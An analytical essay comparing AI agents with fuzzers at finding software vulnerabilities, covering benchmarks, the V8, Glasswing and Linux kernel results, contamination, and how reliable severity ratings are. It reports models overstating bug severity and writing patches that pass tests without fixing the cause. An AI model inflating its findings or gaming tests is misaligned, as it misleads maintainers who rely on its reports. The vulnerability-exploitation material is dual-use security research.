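Sheng and colleagues later ran FuzzingBrain V2 on the 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the finals, and it triggered 36. For half of the vulnerabilities, the system had to examine a recent change, and for the rest it had to search the whole program. In the contest, Team Atlanta's system had triggered 29 of the same 40, and the first version of FuzzingBrain had triggered 14. Sheng and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and it triggered 26.

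The comparison with Team Atlanta isn't fair as a ranking. FuzzingBrain V2 used models that weren't available during the contest, and its developers had competed in the finals, so they could study the challenges and their own failures before building the new version. They also gave it the harness and sanitizer that would expose each bug, whereas the contest systems had to cover every combination. Sheng and colleagues did this to measure detection separately from the ability to run many workers in parallel, which is sensible, but it removes a real part of the contest.

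Some contest failures also had little to do with finding bugs. Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the misses in Wireshark, systemd and libavif to trouble building the software, so they left most of those bugs off their list of 12 "hard" challenges. FuzzingBrain V2 solved nine of the 12 and Team Atlanta solved five. Sheng and colleagues drew up the list after the contest, partly from what most teams had missed, which tends to favour any later system.

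Claude Code is the fairer comparison for FuzzingBrain V2. It got the same correct harness and sanitizer, a model of the same generation, and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. FuzzingBrain V2 worked without human help, for up to two hours on a recent change and four on a whole program. Its lead of 36 to 26 is probably too large to be due to chance, although Sheng and colleagues report only one result for each system.

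The FuzzingBrain V2 evaluation did not include a plain fuzzer. The closest substitute was a version of the system without the fuzzer that runs and mutates the agents' inputs, which left a background fuzzer working from model-written seeds. This version triggered 19 of the 40 bugs, none of them hard, taking about two minutes on average for each. In the full system, the background fuzzer was credited with 21 of the 36 bugs found, but the system still found 35 when the team removed that fuzzer. The agents would evidently have found most of the fuzzer's bugs anyway, only later.

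Feedback from running the program mattered more. Removing the tools that showed an agent which functions its input had executed reduced the total from 36 to 28 and the number of hard bugs from nine to one.

OSS-CRS also tested five coding agents on 51 vulnerabilities from the finals, with identical prompts and three trials each. A bug counted as found if any trial found it.

| Coding agent | Model | Found, of 51 |
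|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 |
| Opencode | GLM-5.1 | 43 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 31 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 |

The same coding agent comes first and last with different models, so the model was responsible for at least half of the best score. Several of these models are small and cheap, so the table is weak evidence of how their makers' strongest models would compare. "Claude Code found 26 of 40" should be quoted with its conditions, because a newer model with three tries and eight hours found 92% of a similar set.

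### Letting a fuzzer attack the agent's assumptions

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) uses the fuzzer to test the agent's reasoning, unlike the hybrids described so far. Normally, when an agent decides a function is safe, it moves on and nothing checks the decision. Code-Augur makes the agent write the assumption behind that decision into the source code as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assertion. If it finds one, either the program has a bug or the agent misunderstood the code. In the second case, the agent corrects the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

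One example is a bug in Little CMS, a colour-management library. The library stores the number of colour channels per pixel in two places, and the two numbers should agree. A check appears to enforce this, but it accepts a "match anything" value without comparing the counts. A file can therefore declare 13 channels for an image that has one. This causes no problem until much later, when another function reads 13 channels from a four-byte buffer and AddressSanitizer reports the error.

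An agent that reads only the check may well conclude that the code is safe, and a fuzzer gets no signal when the two numbers first disagree. The assertion makes the disagreement itself a failure, so the fuzzer no longer has to reach the bad read. For conditions that compare numbers, Code-Augur also rewards the fuzzer for getting closer to a violation, using 14 ranges of distance. Fuzzing of FFmpeg lacked this kind of signal.

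Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur, Claude Code and Atlantis, Team Atlanta's contest system. Each had four hours, 12 processor cores and the same spending cap per challenge. One test set held 39 AIxCC vulnerabilities, and the other held 24 disclosed in the OSV database between February and April 2026. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. "Other" means bugs the systems found in the same programs that were not in the test sets.

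| System | AIxCC, known | AIxCC, other | OSV, known | OSV, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 |

Code-Augur was no better than Claude Code on the known bugs. Its whole advantage was in the other bugs, which are harder to count. Luo and colleagues treated two crashes as the same bug if the top three locations in their stack traces matched, but counting by stack trace greatly overcounted bugs in Klees and colleagues' test.

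Of Code-Augur's 50 other bugs in the OSV programs, 37 came from four versions of one project, gpsd, which reads data from GPS receivers. Luo and colleagues describe a family of gpsd crashes that appear in different places but share one cause, a satellite count that the program copies from incoming data without checking. Developers needed several attempts over four months to fix it. Counting bugs by cause would shrink the total, perhaps by a lot. Code-Augur would probably keep some advantage over Claude Code, because it found other bugs in 12 of the 13 program versions, against five for Claude Code, with results from both models pooled.

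With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur found 117 bugs across both sets. Of these, 54 came from the agent reading code, 45 from a broken assertion and 18 from an ordinary crash during fuzzing. The agent or the fuzzer might have found some of the 45 another way, so the gain from assertions may be smaller than 45. Running Code-Augur without assertions would measure the gain directly.

The second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheap enough for Luo and colleagues to run every test four times and average the results, so its figures are steadier than those from the single Claude runs. Code-Augur again found more bugs in total than Claude Code, 100 to 55, and the two were again close on known bugs, with 38 and 37. Only 30 of Code-Augur's 100 bugs came from broken assertions, because DeepSeek tended to lose track of the long task of writing and revising them.

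*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the work from Imperial College London, points to a limit that better fuzzing would not remove. The assertions are mostly simple, such as a bound on an index. If the model misunderstands what a component is for, it will write that misunderstanding into the code.

All three systems found most of the AIxCC bugs but at most about 40% of the OSV ones. The planted contest bugs may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. But the systems also found many other bugs in the OSV programs, and time spent on those leaves less for the bugs on the list.

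### CyberGym: bugs that a fuzzer found first

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known benchmark for agents. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 C and C++ projects, all from OSS-Fuzz. In the standard task, the agent receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the bug, and must produce an input that triggers it. An attempt succeeds if the input makes a sanitizer fire on the old version but not on the fixed one. This is stricter than counting crashes, because an input that triggers a different bug usually fails.

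OSS-Fuzz found every bug in CyberGym, so a fuzzer backed by the service's full history would score 100% by construction, and an agent can at best match it. The benchmark leaves out bugs that fuzzing missed, bugs without a harness, and bugs that sanitizers cannot detect, which are the areas where agents might have the greatest advantage. A low score shows that an agent cannot yet do something fuzzers have done, but no score can show that it finds bugs better than they do.

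The standard task is also not a search. One description names the function that reads a certain image format and adds that it does not check that a block is at least five bytes long. The agent still has to build a file that gets there, but it knows where to look and what is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how much such hints are worth by running GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent scaffold, with four levels of information:

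| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code only | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the stack trace of the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the fix and the fixed source code | 17.1% |

Descriptions with a median length of 24 words nearly tripled the success rate. Even when given the fix, GPT-4.1 failed five times out of six, so building the input was a large part of the difficulty for models of that time. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks whose known input was under 10 bytes, and about 10 to 15% of those whose known input was over 100 bytes.

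Level 1 scores have risen fast since then. The best result on the full set in Wang and colleagues' paper was 17.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning reached 22% on a random subset of 300 tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, in which the security company depthfirst argues that the industry should move to harder settings. Tech Jacks Solutions lists 67% for Claude Opus 4.8, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, all from Anthropic's own tests. It warns against comparing Mythos Preview's score, which comes from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with scores from the 300-task subset. Models released since April have probably scored higher.

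Scores from agents that get no description of the bug are more relevant to finding bugs, but there are far fewer of them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents ten CyberGym tasks with the harness and a note on the input format, but nothing about the bug. Each run had two hours. They counted any crash as a success and recorded separately whether the agent hit the known bug. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, crashed all ten programs and hit the known bug in eight. Two other scaffolds with the same model each crashed five programs. One hit the known bug in three and the other in five. Codex with GPT-5.5 crashed eight programs and hit the known bug in five.

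These results suggest that recent agents can rediscover many of OSS-Fuzz's bugs with no hint beyond an entry point, which GPT-4.1 almost never managed. However, Lu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and on ten tasks, a difference of eight successes to five could easily be due to chance.

The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that four scaffolds with GPT-4.1 each solved between 7% and 9.4% of the tasks but together solved 18.4%. They take this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. But four runs of one scaffold would also have solved more together than any single run, as Claude Code's three trials did in CRSBench. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the 18.4% comes from differences between the scaffolds.

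### Whether the models had seen the bugs

Because CyberGym's bugs are public, a model could be reproducing an answer from its training data instead of working it out, which is called contamination. Researchers check for this mainly by comparing a model's results on bugs disclosed before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier bugs, contamination is a likely cause.

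Wang and colleagues ran this check on four models and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older bugs and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones. That difference could be real, since the test could easily have missed an effect with only 142 newer bugs, eight of them solved (*p* = 0.13). At level 0, GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of all the tasks and 3.5% of the newer ones, so memory does not seem to have helped it there.

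The check no longer works for current models. CyberGym's newest bug dates from April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data already ran to July 2025, so for that model and later ones the benchmark has no bugs from after the training cutoff to compare. The jump from about 20% to 83.1% is too large to be mostly memory, given how little memory seemed to help the earlier models, but the benchmark can't confirm that.

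Unpublished bugs are a stronger safeguard against memorization. In the Gondar test, 32 of the 54 vulnerabilities had never been public: 15 that Team Atlanta planted and 17 from earlier rounds of AIxCC. Of the other 22, only one had a public triggering input that might resemble the answer. Fleischer and colleagues also searched the agents' logs for CVE numbers and distinctive strings from public exploits, and found none. They report that a simple agent using the same models, given each sink's location but no fuzzer, exploited only 12 to 16 vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence, since a model could remember a bug and still fail to build a valid archive for it.

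Luo and colleagues note that the organisers published the AIxCC finals challenges in May 2026, after the training data of both their models ended. The exception is the nginx web server, which had served as a public demonstration and supplies 14 of their 39 known bugs. On those 14, Code-Augur with Claude found ten and Claude Code nine. On the other 25, each found 23, so the two systems remain tied when nginx is excluded. Neither found a larger share of the public bugs, so there is no sign that the models were recalling them.

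Their OSV set was meant to avoid the problem by using only recent bugs, and it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But OSV did not yet contain any reproducible bugs that were entirely newer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's training data, so Luo and colleagues could only point out that DeepSeek's results resembled Claude's.

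## Agents and fuzzers on live software

Nobody knows how many bugs a live program contains, so researchers who run agents and fuzzers on one can count only what each method reports, and they must decide which reports to include. In the best comparison so far, that decision twice changed which method came out ahead.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8

Groß compared what Fuzzilli and Big Sleep reported on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, between April and September 2026. The period starts in April because Google's automatic Big Sleep pipeline became active then.

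*FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presented the fuzzer as a way to find faults in just-in-time compilers, the parts of an engine that turn JavaScript into machine code while a program runs. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first ones usually pick up new code within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, prompted to review new commits and write a test case for any bug it finds. ClusterFuzz does the initial triage for both and files the bugs in Chrome's issue tracker.

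| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports typed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep has more reports than Fuzzilli in total, but many of its early ones concerned configuration and integration. In one case, a V8 mechanism meant to block unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Such mistakes are real but have little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's reports and 44% of Fuzzilli's, which leaves Fuzzilli with nearly twice as many.

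Keeping only actionable reports, which excludes duplicates, removes 79% of Fuzzilli's remaining reports and 53% of Big Sleep's. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference, although Groß does not break down the discarded reports by cause. A fuzzer tends to keep hitting the same bug, and ClusterFuzz doesn't catch every duplicate. An agent that reads a commit and writes one test case has fewer chances to report the same bug twice.

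Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. If the 82 finds are separate bugs and each was equally likely to come from either side, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 37 would occur about 44% of the time.

The last filter may make both 37 and 45 too low as counts of what each system found. If both systems report the same bug, the developers will probably mark one report as a duplicate and cite the other in the fix, so only one system gets the credit. The comparison also does not give the two systems equal budgets. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and Groß considered it premature to compare costs.

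Still, a tie with Fuzzilli, at least on new V8 code, is a strong result for an agent. Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes the Big Sleep team as saying in 2024, two years earlier, that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent at finding vulnerabilities. Fuzzilli is that kind of fuzzer, and its original developer ran the comparison.

### How many bugs both systems find

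Groß found a 25% overlap in the bugs that the two systems reported. He warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. Once developers fix a bug that one system reported, the other can no longer find it in the current code, so the tracker doesn't show whether it would have found the bug later. Two reports of the same bug can also look different enough that nobody connects them.

Google therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both methods could have found about 60% of them. These experiments avoid the race to report first, but contamination could inflate the estimate by making Big Sleep look better at finding bugs that Fuzzilli had already found. Groß doesn't choose between the two figures. He argues that under either one, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one method, and he recommends that software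 vendors use both.

#### Estimating the bugs that both missed

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many bugs neither system found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

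To apply this to V8, suppose that the 25% means shared bugs divided by all the bugs that either system found. If *m* bugs are shared, then

*m* / (45 + 37 − *m*) = 0.25,

so *m* is about 16.4, and the two systems together found about 66 different bugs. Big Sleep found 16.4 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 44%. If it also found 44% of all the bugs, the total is 45 / 0.44, or about 100. Around 35 of them would still be undiscovered.

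The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. At 60% overlap, *m* is about 31, the total falls to 54, and only about three bugs remain undiscovered. The 60% comes from a different set of bugs, so this is only an illustration. If the 25% instead means a quarter of Fuzzilli's 37 bugs, the total rises to 180.

The method also assumes that the set of bugs stays the same between searches, but V8's developers add bugs with new code and fix the ones that either system reports. Once the first system's bugs are fixed, the second can't find them again, so the overlap is too small and the estimate of the total comes out too high. Unrecognised duplicates have the same effect.

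The assumption that every bug is equally easy to find is also false, and the error from this could go either way. Two made-up examples show how large it can be:

- A program has 200 bugs, of which 50 are easy and 150 are hard. Each method finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each then finds 45 bugs, and on average they share 19.5. Capture-recapture gives a total of 104, about half the true number.
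- A program has 100 bugs. Half suit agents, which find 80% of those while fuzzers find 10%. The other half suit fuzzers, with the percentages reversed. Each method again finds 45 bugs, but they share only eight on average, and the estimate is about 253.

Both patterns are probably present in V8. Some bugs are easier for everyone to find. But in a talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith list concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, among those that remain hard to find through fuzzing. So the estimate of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It also leaves out any bug that neither method could ever find.

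#### Low overlap between similar tools

A 25% overlap may not mean that agents and fuzzers find different kinds of bugs, because agents also overlap very little with each other. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which Echo, a software supply-chain company, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used projects with the same scaffold. Echo reduced their 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 came from only one model each, 20 from two models, and one from all three.

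Three language models with identical scaffolds therefore agreed less often than a fuzzer and an agent did on V8. Some of Echo's 121 issues may not be real, which would lower the overlap because two models will seldom report the same false bug. The result still suggests that much of the difference between Fuzzilli's finds and Big Sleep's could be chance. The missing control is a second, independent Big Sleep campaign on the same code. If two Big Sleep campaigns also shared only a quarter of their finds, the V8 figure would be weak evidence of a difference between fuzzers and agents.

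### Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points

Anthropic has a much broader test than one on V8 alone, but it doesn't include a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues regularly run the company's models on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers grade the worst crash it produces on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over which instructions the program executes next at tier 5.

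Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Claude Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. It crashed about 8.5% of the entry points at the two lowest tiers, versus a little under 4% for the older models. With this many runs, luck cannot plausibly explain the gap.

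The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the older models when each got one attempt. It's weaker evidence about cost-effectiveness, because one run of a stronger model may use far more compute than one run of a weaker one.

The test's implications for fuzzing are less clear. The software was already in OSS-Fuzz, and if the entry points are the projects' existing fuzz harnesses, which seems likely, fuzzers had already had a chance to find these crashes. That would rule out the most common explanation for a fuzzer missing a bug, that nobody had run it on the code. But Carlini and colleagues do not report how many of the 595 crashes were new. OSS-Fuzz's tracker had more than 16,000 unfixed reports around the start of 2025, so an agent could easily rediscover some of them. They describe only the ten tier-5 results as being on fully patched software. Several entry points may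 also lead to the same bug, since there are about seven per repository.

Even if all 595 crashes were new and distinct, they would be slightly fewer than the OSS-Fuzz bugs fixed in one recent month. Mythos Preview also had a backlog of existing bugs to find, as OSS-Fuzz did in its first months. But the fuzzers had already searched the same backlog and missed these crashes.

Anthropic could learn much more from this test at modest expense. It could run the 595 inputs through the harnesses, group the crashes by cause and check them against the tracker. It could then give a current fuzzer the existing corpora and the same budget on the same entry points. If the fuzzer found only a few new crashes, Anthropic would have a real comparison to report.

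### Project Glasswing from candidates to patches

Anthropic's largest totals come from Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, for example, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these findings.

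Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, and those figures are easier to follow. The table's May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which reports numbers compiled by Echo. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and cover all Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
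| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates by May and 17% by November. Nearly all of those were real, but they were probably not a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings, and Echo suspects that the 90.8% figure may mainly reflect the quality of the best candidates. Applying the 94.2% rate to all 37,966 candidates would give about 35,800 real vulnerabilities, but reviewers have confirmed only 6,009.

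"Valid" is also a looser standard than Groß's "actionable". Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if it was already known or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. That is reasonable for testing whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how many useful new ones it finds.

By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. According to the dashboard, these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic and the firms had yet to report more than 4,000 of the findings that the firms had confirmed.

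Of the measures here, the patch count comes closest to Groß's standard. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported bugs by May and 12% by November. Developers had fixed 77% of the OSS-Fuzz reports that Shirai and colleagues collected, but many of those reports were years old.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before disclosure, some developers fix bugs without announcing it, and volunteers were overloaded, with some asking the company to slow down. The first reason no longer applies to the earliest reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 bugs reported by late May, more than 60% of those bugs would still have been unpatched in November, unless Anthropic has missed many unannounced fixes.

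I don't think this shows that the agents' bugs are less worth fixing than the fuzzers'. Projects apply to join OSS-Fuzz and expect its reports, while many of Anthropic's reports arrive unsolicited and in bulk. But until maintainers review the queued candidates, nobody can say how many meet the standard that Groß applied to V8.

### Severity ratings

Headlines about Glasswing usually quote the number of high and critical vulnerabilities, which depends on who rates their severity. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

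Later checks were less favourable. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but confirmed only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. From that rate, Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 candidates with those ratings would eventually yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

Help Net Security reports an independent check on the 27 vulnerabilities that had received CVEs by then. It compared the model's ratings with those from independent scoring and the affected maintainers:

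| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings disagreed for 14 of the 27, and the model overstated the severity in 13 of those. One was a flaw in Temporal, a system that coordinates long-running tasks across servers. Mythos Preview rated it critical because an attacker could control other customers' tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about.

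Twenty-seven is a small sample, and the first vulnerabilities to get CVEs may be unusual. But 13 matches out of 27 (48%) is too far below 89% to be due to chance. The contractors may have judged the code much as the model did, while maintainers know how people deploy the software and what an attacker would already need. Help Net Security similarly says that these things are hard to determine from source code.

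Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW found that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, saw about 30% false positives across its products with several models, although the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its code.

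The Java results from OSS-Fuzz suggested that automatic severity labels on fuzzing reports have a similar weakness. In a fair comparison, the same people would rate the bugs from both methods without knowing which method found each one.

### Firefox, curl and radare2

Firefox is the most impressive single case for agents. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed all 271, so the count does not depend on unreviewed candidates.

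The tenfold increase can't all be credited to the model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Mozilla's AI-assisted work began in February 2026 and that the 271 fixes shipped on 21 April. Mozilla said in May, in an account pancake cites, that more than 100 developers were involved. A large team working for two months will probably find more bugs than a small trial does, whatever model it uses. The published totals also don't show how many of the 271 bugs Mozilla's fuzzers could have found with the same time and staff.

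The counting rule also matters for Firefox. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all were confirmed. But a tenfold increase to 271 vulnerabilities implies a count of no more than 27 for Firefox 148. If the 112 bugs and those 27 or fewer vulnerabilities come from the same campaign, at most a quarter of the confirmed bugs counted as vulnerabilities in that release.

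Pancake maintains radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, and applied to Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects in October 2026. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived, each with a way to reproduce the bug and an AddressSanitizer crash log. Pancake could test every report and found no false positives. radare2 had already been through years of fuzzing and static analysis, and earlier that year pancake had fixed all the bugs found by OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Anthropic's agent still found hundreds more, which fits Echo's finding that different models tend to report different bugs.

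The same approach found almost nothing in curl, a data-transfer program and library that billions of devices use. According to Axios, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in May that Mythos had found one low-severity vulnerability, along with several false positives and an issue that the project considered insignificant. Curl is fuzzed continuously, has had repeated human audits and is already analyzed with several AI tools.

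So the same agent can find one vulnerability in a well-tested project and hundreds of bugs in another. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its million-plus lines handle many complicated file formats. An agent's total reflects the software it searched at least as much as the agent itself, and the same is true of a fuzzer's. Published totals across hundreds of projects hide this variation.

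Stenberg's view of AI reports had changed by the autumn, though not because of Mythos alone. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl ended its bug bounty in February because people were submitting invented bugs, including reports about functions that did not exist. By October, curl was receiving many high-quality reports. Stenberg now considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Stenberg also describes duplicates as a growing problem, because several people run the same tools. Each report can still take hours or days to assess.

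The totals from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent researchers also can't be added together, because some bugs will be counted in more than one total.

### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI published the largest set of findings on a single program. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that, in one run, found, tested and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system used an unreleased OpenAI model.

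The system has separate stages for finding vulnerabilities, validating them, assessing their exploitability and writing patches. It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated environments and turned 948 of them (55%) into working exploits, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

OpenAI's rule for what counts is much stricter than requiring a sanitizer report, so the 948 should not be compared with a fuzzer's crash count. If OpenAI had counted as fuzzing researchers usually do, its figure would have been closer to the 1,724. An exploit that gives an ordinary user full control also settles most of the kind of dispute over severity that arose with the Glasswing ratings.

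The obvious fuzzer to compare it with is Google's syzkaller, which generates short programs made of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs send to the kernel. Syzkaller has been fuzzing Linux for about a decade, and kernel developers have fixed thousands of the bugs it reported, yet at least 948 serious flaws remained. Some are probably new, since developers change the kernel constantly. Others may be in parts syzkaller doesn't reach, because people have to describe each system call to it before it can use the call properly, much as they have to write harnesses for other fuzzers.

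To find out which explanation applies, someone would have to check the 948 against syzkaller's list of unfixed bugs, then replay the triggering programs to see whether syzkaller could have generated them. Turning bugs already on that list into exploits would still be valuable, but the system would not have discovered those bugs.

Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on 847 historical Linux kernel CVEs*, the closest thing to a direct test, lists results from April 2026 for several methods on vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2025. Syzkaller alone took 8.4 hours to find its first vulnerability, and an agent system called VCAO took 3.2 hours. Precision, the share of reports that were correct, was 27% for syzkaller and 68% for VCAO.

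These figures are weak evidence about the 948 flaws. Time to the first find is a poor measure of a long campaign, and contamination may have helped the agents. A fuzzer crash is a real failure, so syzkaller's low precision probably means that many of its crashes did not match a vulnerability on the list, though some of them could still have been real bugs.

OpenAI's patches are not necessarily fixes either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities, varying the prompts and the way the models worked. Both had low success rates, with success defined as closing every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaves. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. OpenAI's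 system may do better, and the company says maintainers are moving quickly. But the number of patches maintainers accept will be a better measure than the number the system wrote.

### Better models or more spending

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, treating finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. It concluded that the improvement in exploitation was real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found the practical gain in discovery unclear, because companies had also started spending far more on looking for vulnerabilities.

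Epoch AI's objection applies to almost every large total above. When Glasswing began, a new model became available, about 50 organisations started looking for bugs at once, and many assigned staff to the work. The number of vulnerabilities would have risen sharply even with an older model. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but a partner that also spends ten times as much could report the same increase without a better model.

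Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points partly answers the objection, because every model had one run at the same targets and Mythos Preview still crashed more than twice as many. However, the runs may have used different amounts of computing. A better test would give Opus 4.6 several runs per entry point, until it had used as much computing as Mythos Preview, and then compare the number of distinct bugs each model found.

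*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with sceptics that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos on most security tasks and cheaper for most uses, but argues that they go too far in dismissing Mythos's advantage in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The sceptics argued in part that the security company AISLE had shown that cheaper models could identify the same bugs as Mythos. The post disputes how well that result replicates. A more basic problem with the argument is that a known bug is much easier to find, as the CyberGym hints showed.

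Sceptics also often cite the curl result, and it is a fair reason not to expect hundreds of bugs in every project. But curl is unusually well tested, so judging the model by that one result would understate its ability, just as judging it by radare2 alone would overstate it.

Epoch AI's review came before the V8 comparison and OpenAI's kernel results, but neither settles the review's doubt. Groß compared an agent with a fuzzer, not a new model with an old one, and did not compare costs. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities in the kernel, which is relevant evidence, but OpenAI sells the models.

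*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by one of the review's co-authors, argues that a shortage of skilled labour has always limited the discovery of serious vulnerabilities. On this view, human researchers sampled the available bugs sparsely, and AI is making the sampling dense. If that is right, searches should overlap more over time. Three models that share one issue out of 121 are still sampling sparsely, and the next search of the same code will probably find many new issues. The duplicates that Stenberg is starting to see may be an early sign that the sampling of curl is becoming dense.

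## Which kinds of bugs each method finds

Two searches of the same code can find different bugs by chance, as the searches with Echo's three models probably did. Agents and fuzzers also differ systematically, because a fuzzer can report only the failures its oracle detects, while an agent that reads source code can also notice that the code breaks a rule its developers had in mind. The agent's advantage should therefore be greatest where nobody has built an oracle.

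### Rules that software can check

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as not misusing memory, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Sanitizers check universal rules, so AddressSanitizer works as well on a database as on a video decoder. Limits on time and memory are also universal. Fuzzers check program-specific rules mainly through assertions, which developers write into the code, and report any input that makes one fail. OSS-Fuzz's reports therefore consist mostly of crashes, hangs, memory errors and failed assertions.

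Fuzzers can also look for wrong answers if someone writes a suitable check. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from `regex`, a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". In "zabb", the first match should be the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only "b". The bug didn't cause a crash, and another developer's general-purpose fuzzer missed it.

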